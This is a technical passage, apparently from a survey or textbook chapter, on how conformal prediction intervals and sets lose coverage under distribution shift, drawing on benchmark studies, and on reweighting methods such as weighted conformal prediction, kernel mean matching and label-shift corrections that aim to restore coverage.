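- In the hardest shift, five datasets had test data entirely outside the training range. Models trained on concrete up to 28 days old, for instance, had to predict the strength of older concrete. The other two datasets had conditional shifts: jet engines with a new type of fault, and the air-quality sensor in its first winter.

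| Method | Random split | Overlapping shift | Worst group, overlapping shift | Hardest shift | Width under hardest shift, as share of outcome's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% |
| Conformalized quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% |
| Gaussian process | 93% | 87% | 79% | 70% | 56% |
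| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% |
| NGBoost | 88% | 81% | 72% | 40% | 15% |

On random splits, all four conformal methods had at least 94.6% coverage on every dataset. Under the overlapping shift, average coverage fell by only a few percentage points, but for most methods, coverage in the worst group was 5 to 10 points below the average. In three datasets, the groups were ranges of the variable that shifted, so the worst group was the one furthest from the training data.

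Under the hardest shift, average coverage was between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always give a finite interval. The twelfth method, which reweights the calibration data, gave no finite interval for most points. Mean coverage was 81% on the jet-engine and air-quality-sensor data, but 46% on the five datasets that required extrapolation, where individual results ranged from 0% to 100%.

Tree models did especially badly at extrapolation. A decision tree sorts inputs with a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a building's glazing area exceeds 20%, and predicts from the training points with the same answers. Increasing the glazing area past the last threshold changes none of the answers, so the prediction stays the same. In one dataset, heating demand rose with glazing area, and the training data stopped at 25% glazing. At 40% glazing, two tree-based methods predicted an average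 of 22.8 kWh per square metre, the value they learned at 25%. The true average was 25.4.

The ends of the interval also stay constant outside the training range, because they come from the same trees. Conformal calibration can't correct this, because it sets q from errors inside that range, where the predictions were accurate. Tree-based intervals, whether conformal or not, covered 2% to 4% of the buildings with 40% glazing. In a dataset of sailing yachts, whose resistance rises steeply at high speed, they covered none of the fastest runs.

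A Gaussian process has the opposite problem, intervals that are too wide. It predicts from nearby training points, and a function called the kernel sets how quickly a point's influence fades with distance. Far from all the training data, the prediction therefore returns to a default average and the interval grows to a default width. On a dataset about wear in a ship's turbine, a Gaussian process with the standard kernel covered every test point, but its intervals were twice as wide as the outcome's entire range. Such intervals are uninformative, because the range from the lowest to the highest outcome would also cover every point and is half as wide.

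Those intervals come from a run with fixed settings. When the researchers chose each method's kernel by validation on the original data, coverage on the ship dataset fell from 100% to 80% for the Gaussian process and from 100% to 54% for its conformal version. On the heating data, the same procedure raised the conformal version's coverage from 25% to 72%. Validation could not identify the better kernel because the original data contain no information about the region being predicted. Across all the tuned methods, improvements on validation data were almost uncorrelated with improvements under the hardest shift (correlation 0.04).

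Lawal and colleagues also measured the effect of calibrating on records from engines used in training, the same mistake as in the earlier engine example. When they calibrated on randomly chosen records instead of whole engines, split conformal coverage on new engines fell from 96% to 90%, and in the worst band of remaining engine life it fell from 90% to 78%. The intervals were also 24% narrower, so the faulty procedure would have looked better to anyone comparing only widths.

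Seven datasets are too few to rank the methods reliably, and there was no statistically detectable difference in their Winkler scores. Four of the datasets come from simulators or towing-tank tests. Only the air-quality sensor dataset comes from a real deployment over time. The Gaussian processes had the lowest coverage on it, about 71%, although they had the highest on the datasets that required extrapolation.

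### Steel from a new source

Wider intervals don't necessarily make up for a shift in the data. Volkov and colleagues analysed results from SteelBench, a benchmark for predicting the strength of steel from its composition and heat treatment. The intervals were built using conformalized quantile regression with a 90% coverage target. The tests differed in which records they withheld: random records, whole grades of steel, whole families of related grades, or all records from one source of measurements.

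| Withheld for testing | Coverage | Mean width (megapascals) |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 91.0% | 378 |
| Whole grades | 83.1% | 357 |
| Whole families | 76.1% | 385 |
| Whole sources | 37.6% | 412 |

On unseen sources, the intervals were 9% wider than on random records, but coverage was 53 percentage points lower because the errors grew much more than the intervals did. In a separate run with a similar model, the root mean squared error was 114 megapascals on random records and 277 on unseen sources. If errors grow 2.4-fold and their distribution keeps the same shape, keeping the same coverage requires intervals 2.4 times as wide, or more than 900 megapascals.

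Coverage would still have been about 54% if errors of that size were normal and centred on zero. The actual coverage was lower, which suggests that the model is off by a similar amount for many steels from the same source, perhaps because sources differ in how they measure or what they test. A test on 60 laboratory measurements fits this explanation, since the model's squared error was more than six times that of predicting the laboratory's average every time.

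An engineer can't tell from the interval alone that coverage has dropped. In a demonstration, the prediction system gives quenched and tempered AISI 4340 steel a predicted strength of 1,746 megapascals, with a 90% interval from 1,546 to 1,945. Intervals about this wide contain the measured strength for nine in ten randomly chosen records, but for fewer than four in ten records from a new source. These coverage figures come from published result tables, which don't include the individual predictions needed to calculate their uncertainty.

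### Eight tasks during the pandemic

The same distribution shift can greatly reduce one model's coverage without affecting another's. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, studied eight classification tasks from one supply-chain database. Lee trained the models on records from before February 2020, calibrated them on half of the records from February to July 2020, and tested them on later records. The target coverage was 90%, and each result is an average over 50 models trained with different random seeds.

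| Predicted label | Number of labels | Top input's share of importance | Coverage, Feb–July 2020 | Coverage after July 2020 | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment terms | 137 | 54% | 90.8% | 13.7% | 77.1 |
| Shipping conditions | 45 | 51% | 93.5% | 21.8% | 71.6 |
| Shipping point | 69 | 49% | 91.2% | 72.7% | 18.5 |
| Sales group | 459 | 47% | 83.6% | 12.4% | 71.2 |
| Sales office | 25 | 43% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |
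| Delivery terms, per item | 13 | 29% | 95.0% | 83.7% | 11.3 |
| Plant | 35 | 24% | 92.0% | 81.4% | 10.6 |
| Delivery terms, per order | 13 | 24% | 95.5% | 87.0% | 8.5 |

Every calibration set had more than 35,000 records, so small samples don't explain the losses. But random variation between models does matter for two tasks. For the shipping point, average coverage was 73% and the median was 90%, because most models kept their coverage and a few failed badly. For the sales group, the average was 12% and the median was 0.5%, because most models failed badly and a few kept their coverage.

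The calibration data already came from the first months of the pandemic, so the coverage losses reflect changes between those months and the period after July, when the models were also older.

The table's third column shows a warning sign that Lee proposes computing before deployment. The SHAP method divides each prediction among the inputs according to how much each contributed. Lee averages the sizes of these contributions over the validation data and calculates the largest input's share of the total. Lee considers a model vulnerable if this share is above 40%.

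The idea is that a model relying on one input has little other information to use when that input becomes misleading. Lee illustrates this with a simplified model that takes a weighted average of the probabilities suggested by the top input and by the other inputs. Suppose the other inputs give the correct label a probability of 0.8, and the top input now gives it zero. If the top input has a weight of 20%, the correct label still gets 0.64. With a weight of 50%, it gets 0.4 and may drop out of the prediction set. The calculation is only an illustration, because boosted trees don't average probabilities this way.

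A dominant input does not reduce coverage if its values stay the same between the training and test data. In two of the worst tasks, the main input was a sales document's number, and only about 2% of its values appeared in both sets. In the sales office task, where the selling organization was an important input, the overlap was 61% and coverage barely changed.

Across the eight original tasks, the rank correlation between the top input's share and the coverage loss was 0.83. Adding eight datasets from other fields raised it to 0.85, but that figure is weaker evidence than it looks because four of the added datasets had no real shift and would have kept their coverage whatever the top input's share. Among the four with a documented shift, the warning sign correctly flagged a forest-cover dataset that lost 82 points and missed a network-intrusion dataset that lost 16. Lee picked the 40% threshold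 after seeing a gap in the shares of the eight original tasks, and describes it as exploratory.

The diagnostic also depends on the type of model. All the losses in the table come from LightGBM, a program for gradient-boosted trees. The correlation was 0.67 and 0.55 for two other boosting programs, 0.43 for a neural network and 0.30 for random forests, but with only eight tasks, none of these differs reliably from zero. The neural network's coverage fell by 78 points on the sales group task, even though its top input had a share of only 28%. The choice of model mattered as much as the data in these tests. LightGBM lost 71.6 points of coverage on the shipping conditions task, while CatBoost, another boosting program, lost 1.1. On the shipping point task, CatBoost lost 61.8 points and LightGBM lost 18.5.

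Standard shift detectors failed to predict the size of the coverage loss because they compare inputs regardless of which ones the model uses. Lee applied three of them, including a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones. All three found a shift in all eight tasks, but their readings had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the coverage loss. A separate measure of input change had the same value for all five order-level tasks, although their losses ranged from 0.1 to 77.1 points. It was higher for the three item-level tasks, which lost at most 18.5 points.

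### Models that become more confident

Lee found that the models became more confident on the three worst tasks, and their prediction sets shrank. A user who watched only the predicted probabilities would have thought the models were improving.

In Lee's results, accuracy on shipping conditions rose by 11.9 points while coverage fell by 71.6 points. The scoring method may partly explain this. Lee used adaptive prediction sets, which score a label by adding up the probabilities from the most likely label down to that label. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.98, its score is 0.98. With a cutoff of 0.9, the set excludes that label and every less likely one, so it is empty even though the model's first choice was right. Some versions of the method prevent this by always including the most likely label. If Lee's version did not, part of the coverage loss may come from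 empty sets rather than wrong predictions.

Coverage can fall when a language model becomes more confident, even if neither the data nor the trained model has changed. Lowering the temperature setting concentrates the model's probability on the likeliest answers. Quantization saves memory by storing the model's numbers at lower precision. Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, tested eight small language models at 4-bit precision and a temperature of 0.5 on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Coverage averaged 90.2% when they calibrated with the same settings, but 63.9% when they calibrated with other combinations of precision and temperature, with a low of 50.8%.

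Lowering the temperature can remove the correct answer from a prediction set without changing the order of the options. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives three options probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the correct option is one of those with 0.2. If the cutoff admits every option with at least 0.15, the set contains the correct one. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives 0.82, 0.09 and 0.09. With the same cutoff, the set now contains only the first option, which is wrong.

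Doula and Mühlhäuser found the worst coverage losses at low temperatures. Other combinations caused mild losses or even excess coverage, depending on the model and the questions. Unlike most coverage failures, this one is easy to avoid if the developer knows the deployment settings and calibrates with them.

### A kidney-disease model in another hospital

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) tests five classifiers for chronic kidney disease using records of 400 patients from a hospital in India. Among 61 held-out patients, every classifier gave all the sick patients higher risk scores than all the healthy ones. The conformal sets, calibrated on 60 other patients, contained the true diagnosis for between 80% and 98% of the test patients, depending on the classifier, against a target of 90%.

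On 97 patients from a hospital in Boston, coverage was between 21% and 25%. The classifiers now ranked patients about as well as chance.

Logistic regression gave each Boston patient exactly one label and was right for 23 of them. The number of patients with the disease was also 23, so the model may have labelled everyone as sick. A boosted-tree model returned an empty set for about half the patients.

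Eniolade presents the experiment as a stress test, not as an estimate of how such a model would do in practice. The disease was present in 62.5% of the Indian patients and 23.7% of the Boston patients. Seven of the 24 inputs were missing in Boston, and Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian data. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed to the result. The Boston records are also a small demonstration sample meant for developing software.

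Restoring coverage would have made the sets nearly useless here. A classifier with no information about which Boston patients are sick could cover 76% of them by labelling everyone healthy, but to reach 90% it would have to return both labels for about 58% of patients. A shift that destroys accuracy therefore makes the sets uninformative even if the user can recalibrate.

### Classes with almost no coverage

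The earlier example of a group with no coverage has a real counterpart in image labelling. *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) examines the vision-language models CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP, which label a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible labels, without training on that task. The researchers calibrated adaptive prediction sets at a 90% target on 25,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, then tested the sets on sketches of the same classes.

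Overall coverage on the sketches was about 86% for each model, but between 10% and 12% of classes had coverage below 70%, and the worst had 0%. Chance can't explain this, because with about 50 sketches per class, almost no class would fall below 70% if its true coverage were 90%. Part of the problem existed before the shift. The worst class was covered only about 20% of the time on ordinary photographs, though with few test images per class, the lowest of 1,000 estimates will tend to be below that class's true coverage.

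Easy pictures keep the overall coverage high. The set contained the correct label at least 97% of the time when the model's first choice was right, but only 65% to 75% of the time when it was wrong. Coverage is therefore far below the average for classes that the model usually gets wrong.

A developer can't easily identify these classes beforehand. A class's coverage on sketches correlated at about 0.7 with the model's accuracy on sketches of that class, but only at 0.06 to 0.19 with accuracy, confidence and coverage on photographs. Calibrating each class separately on photographs didn't help either, because the cutoffs that worked for photographs had little relation to those needed for sketches. Raising the coverage target to 99.9% still left CLIP's worst class with only 31% coverage, even though the prediction sets averaged 453 of the 1,000 labels.

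Larger models didn't solve the problem either. The largest SigLIP model labelled 73% of sketches correctly, compared with 66% for the smallest, but 11% of classes still had coverage below 70%. Only calibration on labelled sketches of every class helped the worst classes much. It raised the lowest coverage to 75%, with sets of 39 labels on average.

### Smaller sets tend to lose more coverage

Researchers noticed early on that conformal methods designed to produce smaller prediction sets were more prone to losing coverage. Yilmaz and Heckel (2022) calibrated image classifiers for 90% coverage on ImageNet photographs and tested them on sketches (*Test-time recalibration of conformal predictors under distribution shift based on unlabeled examples*). Adaptive prediction sets included the correct label for 64% of the sketches, while two methods that produce smaller sets did so for only 38%.

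Subtler changes in the data also reduced coverage. In one test, a classifier learned the label "domestic cat" from tiger cats and Egyptian cats and was then tested on Persian and Siamese cats. Across 17 animal categories split this way, adaptive prediction sets contained the correct label 68% of the time.

Sharma and Dutta found the same pattern with newer models. These averages are over their three models and four shifted sets of images:

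| Score | Average coverage | Average number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| One minus the label's probability | 69.8% | 2.0 |
| Adaptive, with a penalty for low-ranked labels | 81.8% | 4.3 |
| Adaptive | 84.2% | 9.6 |

Two of the four image sets had only 200 possible labels, so the set sizes are only a rough guide.

All three scores reach 90% coverage on ordinary photographs, where the unlikely labels in the larger sets are rarely needed. After a shift, the classifier ranks the correct label lower more often, so a method that leaves out unlikely labels to keep its sets small is more likely to miss it.

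Similarly, in the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues, ranking the 11 methods by average interval width under the hardest shift gives nearly the same order as ranking them by coverage. NGBoost had the narrowest intervals and the lowest coverage, and the conformal Gaussian process had the widest intervals and the highest coverage.

Width alone is still poor protection against lost coverage. On sketches, CLIP's adaptive sets averaged 26.7 labels and SigLIP's 9.3, yet both covered 86%. CLIP spreads its probability more thinly over the labels, so it needs more of them for the same coverage. Size is therefore most reliable as a guide to robustness when the scores use the same model. Even then, wider intervals can be less robust if the extra width falls on easy cases. In the earlier example with two noise levels, constant-width intervals were the widest on average but covered the hard cases least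 often, so they would lose the most coverage if hard cases became more common.

### What separates severe losses from mild ones

Growth in the model's errors is the best single explanation for the lost coverage. Lawal and colleagues compared typical error before and after the hardest shift for 77 combinations of method and dataset, and found that growth in error had a rank correlation of 0.74 with loss of coverage.

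The sizes of the coverage losses also roughly match a simple calculation. If errors are normal and the width is fixed, a 95% interval covers 84% of outcomes when errors grow 1.4-fold, 67% when they double, 27% when they grow 5.6-fold and 2% when they grow 70-fold. In the benchmark, the median growth was 1.4-fold for the power plant and the jet engines, 2-fold for the air-quality sensor, 3.6-fold for concrete, 5.6-fold for heating, 14-fold for the ship turbine and 70-fold for the yachts. For these seven values, the calculation gives an average coverage of 45%. Split conformal intervals, which have a fixed width, covered 48%.

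Methods can do better than this if their intervals widen where the errors grow. The deep ensemble's intervals did widen, with a median rank correlation of 0.65 between width and error across the datasets, but they didn't widen enough, and their coverage was 60%. Split conformal prediction had some of the smallest errors under the hardest shift, but it covered less than the deep ensemble because its intervals stayed the same width.

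Before outcomes arrive, a user can't measure how much the errors have grown, but a test on withheld data gives some idea. Lawal and colleagues recommend selecting that data by the variable that will change in use, such as the latest months or the highest speeds, and measuring coverage on it. In SteelBench, measured coverage was 91% when random records were withheld and 38% when whole sources were withheld.

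A backtest can only measure the coverage lost to changes that have already happened. When Lee trained the supply-chain models on 2018 data, calibrated them on the first half of 2019 and tested them on the second half, no task lost more than 2 points of coverage. The payment-terms task lost none in that test, but it lost 77 points in 2020.

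## Can reweighting the calibration data restore coverage?

When only the inputs have changed, a user can restore coverage without collecting new outcomes, by giving more weight to the calibration points that resemble the deployment data. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method, weighted conformal prediction, in 2019. Its guarantee is exact if the user knows how the inputs have changed. But weighting makes the interval depend on fewer calibration points, and if too few calibration points resemble a new input, the interval becomes infinite.

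### The weighted quantile

The weights are density ratios. Suppose long-distance orders made up 10% of the delivery firm's calibration data but make up 55% of its new orders. A long-distance order then has a density ratio of 0.55/0.10 = 5.5. Short-distance orders fell from 90% to 45%, so their ratio is 0.5.

The method changes only the choice of q:

1. Find the density ratio of every calibration point and of the new input x.
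2. Divide each of these n + 1 weights by their total, so that they become shares adding up to 1.
3. Sort the calibration scores and add up their shares, starting from the smallest score. Take as q the score at which the running total reaches 1 − α.
4. If the total never gets that far, return an infinite interval.

The new input's outcome is unknown, so it has a share but no score, and the method treats its score as infinite. If every weight is 1, each share is 1/(n + 1) and the rule selects the usual rank k. Multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the shares, so the user needs to know the density ratio only up to a constant factor.

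Reweighting restores coverage for nearly the same reason that the ordinary method has it. If we see all n + 1 points without knowing which one is new, and the data are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the new one. After the shift, a long-distance order is more likely to be new than a short one. With one order of each kind, the probability that the long one is new and the short one old is proportional to 0.55 × 0.90 = 0.495, and the probability of the reverse is proportional to 0.45 × 0.10 = 0.045. The long-distance order is therefore the new one with probability 0.495/0.540, or about 92%, which equals its share of the weights, 5.5/6.

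The same calculation works for any number of points. The relation of outcome to input cancels out because covariate shift leaves it unchanged. The new score is therefore a random draw from the n + 1 scores, with the shares as probabilities, and it falls at or below the weighted quantile with probability at least 1 − α. This guarantee requires that every input possible in deployment was also possible in calibration.

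### Fewer points that count

With 100 calibration deliveries, 90 short and 10 long, the weights add up to 90 × 0.5 + 10 × 5.5 = 100. A new long-distance order adds another 5.5, so its share of the total weight is 5.5/105.5, or 5.2%. The calibration points hold the remaining 94.8%, so a 90% interval is finite but a 95% interval is infinite. A new short-distance order has a share of only 0.5%, so its interval is finite at both levels.

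The interval is infinite when the new point's share of the total weight, including its own, exceeds α. At the 95% level, this happens when its weight is more than 1/19 of the calibration points' combined weight.

Even the finite interval depends on very few deliveries. At the 90% level, the scores above q can have a total weight of at most 5.05 when the new order is long-distance. Each long-distance delivery has a larger weight than that, so q can't be smaller than the largest error among the ten long-distance deliveries.

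The effective sample size measures this loss. It is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights:

100² / (90 × 0.5² + 10 × 5.5²) = 10,000/325 ≈ 31.

The 100 deliveries are about as informative as 31 equally weighted ones.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested reweighting on 1,503 records of noise from NASA wing sections. They fitted a linear regression to a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter, and resampled the rest to create a covariate shift with a known density ratio. Over 5,000 random splits, ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting the calibration data by the known density ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

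Coverage also varied more from split to split than it had without the shift. To find out why, the researchers ran the ordinary method on unshifted data, with the number of calibration points reduced to the effective sample size. Coverage varied almost as much as it had under the shift, so the smaller effective sample accounts for the extra variation.

An infinite interval counts as a success under the coverage guarantee. If half the new inputs get infinite intervals, the finite ones need to cover only 80% of their outcomes for overall coverage to reach 90%.

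### Estimating the density ratio

Users rarely know the density ratio, so they have to estimate it from unlabelled deployment inputs. A common method is to train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from deployment, the input's weight is proportional to the odds, p/(1 − p).

Estimated weights worked well on the wing data, with 91.0% coverage from both logistic regression and random forests. But the conditions were favorable, because the data had only five inputs and the density ratio had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The random forests sometimes produced much longer intervals. In about 2% of cases they gave a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so the researchers limited all probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99.

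Large weights are hard to estimate because the odds, p/(1 − p), rise steeply as p approaches 1. Raising p from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the weight, from 49 to 99. When the weights are estimated, the coverage guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are.

Kernel density estimation is an alternative. It estimates how common each input is in each of the two datasets, then divides one estimate by the other. The amount of data it needs grows rapidly with the number of input variables.

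Even with exact weights, reweighting can greatly reduce the effective sample size when many inputs shift. Suppose d independent, normally distributed inputs each shift by δ standard deviations. In large samples, the effective sample size is a fraction e^(−dδ²) of the actual sample size. For a shift of half a standard deviation, that fraction is 78% with one input, 29% with five, 8% with ten and less than 1% with twenty. With twenty inputs, hardly any calibration point resembles the new data in all of them at once, even though each input has shifted only slightly.

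If the calibration and deployment inputs don't overlap at all, the density ratio has no finite value and no choice of weights can help. This happened in the earlier simulation, where the inputs moved from between 0 and 1 to near 3.

### Why the weighted method abstains

Inaccurate weights and a small effective sample need different remedies, and Lawal and colleagues tried to separate the two problems in their engineering benchmark. They weighted conformalized quantile regression, with a 95% coverage target, using weights from a logistic-regression classifier. Under the hardest shift, the method abstained on 85% of test points on average, and on 98% in the five datasets that required extrapolation. Abstaining was reasonable in those five because the calibration data contained no information about the errors to expect.

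Under the overlapping shift, the method abstained mainly on datasets with a small effective sample:

| Dataset | Effective sample size | Abstained | Coverage when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engines | 203 | 1% | 96% |
| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 97% |
| Ship turbine | 130 | 0% | 94% |
| Air-quality sensor | 125 | 0% | 97% |
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 95% |
| Heating | 12 | 54% | 94% |
| Yachts | 7 | 76% | 90% |

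For every dataset except the jet engines, the researchers had created the overlapping shift with a formula, so they knew the exact density ratio. With exact weights, the method abstained on 28% of points and covered 94% of the rest, compared with 26% and 95% with estimated weights. Most of the difference came from the concrete data, where the effective sample size was 28 with exact weights and 38 with estimated ones. The classifier probably smoothed out the most extreme weights.

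Better estimates of the density ratio would therefore not have made the method produce finite intervals more often. The intervals were infinite because too few calibration points resembled the new inputs. Collecting more calibration data would help, because doubling the calibration set roughly doubles its total weight, so a new input can have twice the weight before its interval becomes infinite.

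Estimation error can cause abstention even when the data haven't shifted. On unshifted yacht data, the correct weights are all 1, and the roughly 31 calibration points are enough for a finite 95% interval. But the method abstained on 31% of test points. The classifier fit chance differences between the two sets of inputs as if they were a shift, and the resulting uneven weights reduced the effective sample size to 19.

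The effective sample size is also a poor indicator of extrapolation, because it depends only on the calibration points' weights. For the ship turbine under the hardest shift, it was 86, yet the method abstained on every point because the new inputs' weights were so large. Even the few intervals the method gives can miss the true value too often. On the concrete data under the hardest shift, it gave intervals for only 3% of points, about eight per run, and covered 67% of them.

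### Limiting the weights

Kernel mean matching chooses the weights directly, without estimating a density ratio. It seeks weights that make the weighted average of each function in a large family of smooth functions of the inputs match between the calibration points and the deployment inputs, where only the calibration points are weighted. *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026) uses this method to calibrate prediction sets. It requires the weights to average about 1 and caps each one, at 30 in the experiments, so that no single point dominates.

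They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, coverage differs from the target by at most

B × mismatch + 2ε + (5 + √(½ log(1/δ))) / √(effective sample size).

The mismatch is the largest remaining difference between the averages. B describes how complicated the relation between inputs and scores is, and ε describes how well the smooth functions can approximate it. A lower limit on the weights increases the effective sample size but leaves more mismatch. The bound helps explain this trade-off, but it guarantees little because, with δ = 0.05, the last term alone is 20 percentage points at an effective sample size of 1,000 and more than 100 points at 31.

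The method gives the new point no share of the total weight, so it doesn't abstain automatically. Laghuvarapu and colleagues therefore add a selective version, which also assigns each deployment input a weight between 0 and 1. It chooses the calibration and deployment weights together to get the best match, keeps the half of the deployment inputs with the highest weights, and repeats the matching for those. The coverage result then applies only to the inputs it keeps.

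They tested both versions on five tasks of predicting properties of drug-like molecules, such as toxicity. The test molecules were the 15% furthest from the average molecule in structure, and most methods computed weights from 64 numbers in the prediction network's last layer. The researchers measured the gap between actual and target coverage at nine targets from 50% to 90%:

| Weights | Average gap (percentage points) | Smallest and largest gap by dataset |
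|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4 | 3.4 to 42.4 |
| Kernel density estimation, 64 dimensions | 24.2 | 9.6 to 36.4 |
| Classifier | 17.8 | 2.0 to 39.6 |
| Kernel density estimation, 8 dimensions | 14.0 | 3.1 to 32.9 |
| Kernel mean matching | 11.3 | 2.8 to 31.9 |
| Kernel mean matching, selective | 6.3 | 0.9 to 21.3 |

Weighting can make coverage worse. On a dataset about blocking HIV replication, classifier weights increased the coverage gap from 18.5 to 29.7 points. Kernel density estimation improved considerably on average when the researchers reduced the 64 numbers to 8.

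Laghuvarapu and colleagues report that their method cuts the coverage gap by more than half. That figure compares the selective version with kernel density estimation in 8 dimensions. Without selection, the reduction is 19%. Much of the improvement therefore comes from making predictions for only half the molecules, while the other methods made predictions for all of them. Even with selection, the gap was 21 points on the hardest dataset, which concerns whether molecules can enter the brain from the blood.

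Doubly robust calibration, which Yachong Yang, Arun Kumar Kuchibhotla and Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen proposed in 2022, protects against inaccurate weights by adding a second model. This model predicts the probability that the score at a given input is at most q. For each candidate q, the method estimates deployment coverage in two steps:

1. Average the model's predictions over the deployment inputs.
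2. Check the predictions against the actual calibration scores, and add the weighted average of the differences as a correction.

The method then picks the q at which the estimated coverage equals 1 − α. If the second model is accurate, the differences average out to zero whatever the weights are. If the weights are accurate, the correction removes the model's errors. When both are slightly wrong, the error in the estimated coverage is roughly the product of the two errors, so weights that are off by 10% and predictions that are off by 10 percentage points distort it by only about 1 point. The guarantee is approximate and relies on large samples. The method doesn't solve the problem of missing overlap, because the second model has to extrapolate where there are no calibration points.

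### When a few numbers describe the shift

The density ratio is much easier to estimate if the shift has a simple cause. Tibshirani and colleagues give the example of predicting life expectancy from thousands of genetic measurements, which depend on a person's ancestry. If only the mix of ancestries changes, the density ratio for a person's whole record is the ratio for their ancestry group, and nobody has to model the genetic measurements. A hospital could similarly ask another hospital for prediction intervals without revealing which of its patients have some sensitive characteristic. It would share each patient's other inputs and the overall proportion of patients with that characteristic. This works if patients with the same characteristic have similar records in both hospitals.

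Correcting for label shift also takes only a few numbers, one for each outcome. In 2021, Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas developed a version that weights each calibration point by its label's new frequency divided by its old one. When the method tests whether a label belongs in the prediction set, it gives the new point that label's weight. The proof is the same as for covariate shift, with outcomes in place of inputs. If flu rises from a fifth of patients to half, and the rest have colds, each calibration patient with flu gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 and each with a cold gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

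The user can estimate the new label frequencies without new diagnoses. Suppose the classifier's first choice is flu for 80% of flu patients and 10% of patients with colds, and is now flu for 45% of all patients. If s is the share of patients with flu, then 0.8s + 0.1(1 − s) = 0.45, so s is 50%. This estimate is unreliable if the classifier barely distinguishes the labels. With rates of 50% and 40% instead of 80% and 10%, an error of one point in the observed share would change the estimate of s by ten points.

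If every label has enough calibration points, calibrating each label separately avoids the need for weights. For example, if the sets cover at least 90% of patients with flu and at least 90% of patients with colds, they cover at least 90% of any mixture of the two groups.

Wang and colleagues deal with data that consist of known groups in unknown proportions. They train a classifier to estimate the probability λₖ that a new input belongs to group k, and choose the smallest q that satisfies

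λ₁m₁/(n₁ + 1) + … + λ_K m_K/(n_K + 1) ≥ 1 − α,

where group k has nₖ calibration points, of which mₖ have scores of at most q. One version uses the probabilities for each new input separately. Another averages them over all the new inputs and uses a single q. The averaged version guarantees coverage as long as the estimated proportions are correct on average, even if the classifier often puts individual inputs in the wrong group.

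The researchers tested this on ImageNet photographs from 26 groups of three classes each, mixed in 100 random proportions. With a vision transformer and a 90% target, ordinary conformal prediction had an average coverage of 90.5%, but coverage varied across the mixtures with a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. The averaged version reduced this to 0.6 points, the same as using the true proportions.

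Its average coverage was 91.2%, slightly more than requested. The likely cause is the "+ 1" in each group's denominator, which adds about 1.3 points when a group has only 75 calibration images. In a test with 17 classes per group, and therefore far more images, average coverage was 90.1%.

If the groups are unknown, Wang and colleagues keep only the calibration points most similar to the new input and weight them by similarity. This also made coverage vary less across mixtures, though knowing the groups reduced the variation more. They used the same approach to detect false answers from Llama 3 8B, a small language model, when the mix of trivia and mathematics questions changed. The share of false answers caught stayed closer to the target than with ordinary calibration.

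### A worked case: questions from a new subject

Weighting is particularly difficult for language models, because text has a huge number of dimensions and prompts on a new subject may have little in common with the calibration prompts. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, adapt the weighted method to this situation:

1. Turn each calibration prompt, and a batch of unlabelled prompts on the new subject, into an embedding. This is a list of 384 numbers that places prompts with similar meanings close together.
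2. Train a classifier to tell the two sets of embeddings apart, and use its odds to weight the calibration prompts.
3. Give every new prompt the same weight, λ, equal to the largest calibration weight.
4. Take the weighted quantile as before.

The weights depend on the whole batch, so every prompt in it gets the same q, although the paper describes the weighting as based on closeness to the test prompt.

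Fixing λ prevents most of the abstention. Suppose the calibration weights are those of the 100 deliveries, and a new prompt has an estimated density ratio of 50. The original method would give the prompt 50/150, or 33%, of the total weight, and the prediction set would contain every possible answer. With λ = 5.5, the prompt's share is 5.2%, so the 90% set can exclude some answers.

In exchange, the user gives up the exact guarantee. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α minus a weighted sum of total-variation distances, which extends the bound of Barber and colleagues to weights that depend on the data. Those distances remain even when the weights are exactly right, whereas the original method then guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α.

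The method becomes more conservative as the effective sample size, m, shrinks. λ's share is between 1/(m + 1) and 1/(√m + 1), which is 0.2% to 5% when m is 400 and 3% to 15% when m is 31.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 six-option questions from 17 subjects in MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of subjects and 16 older open models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The target coverage was 90%.

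With ordinary conformal prediction, every model's coverage fell well below 90% on some pairs. For several models, it was below 90% on more than half the pairs. The weighted method raised the median coverage of every model and left fewer pairs below the target. It helped most on the pairs with the lowest coverage. It also made prediction sets somewhat larger for all models. The researchers present these results as charts, without a table of coverage or set sizes.

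They argue that the method does more than enlarge every set, because coverage barely changed on pairs that had already reached 90%. However, λ alone could produce this pattern. A classifier can easily separate very different subjects, which tends to concentrate the weights. λ then makes up a larger share of the total weight and enlarges the sets. In another test, reducing λ below the largest calibration weight lowered coverage on pairs with large shifts, so at least part of the gain depends on λ. A comparison with ordinary conformal prediction at a higher coverage target would help show how much the weights contribute.

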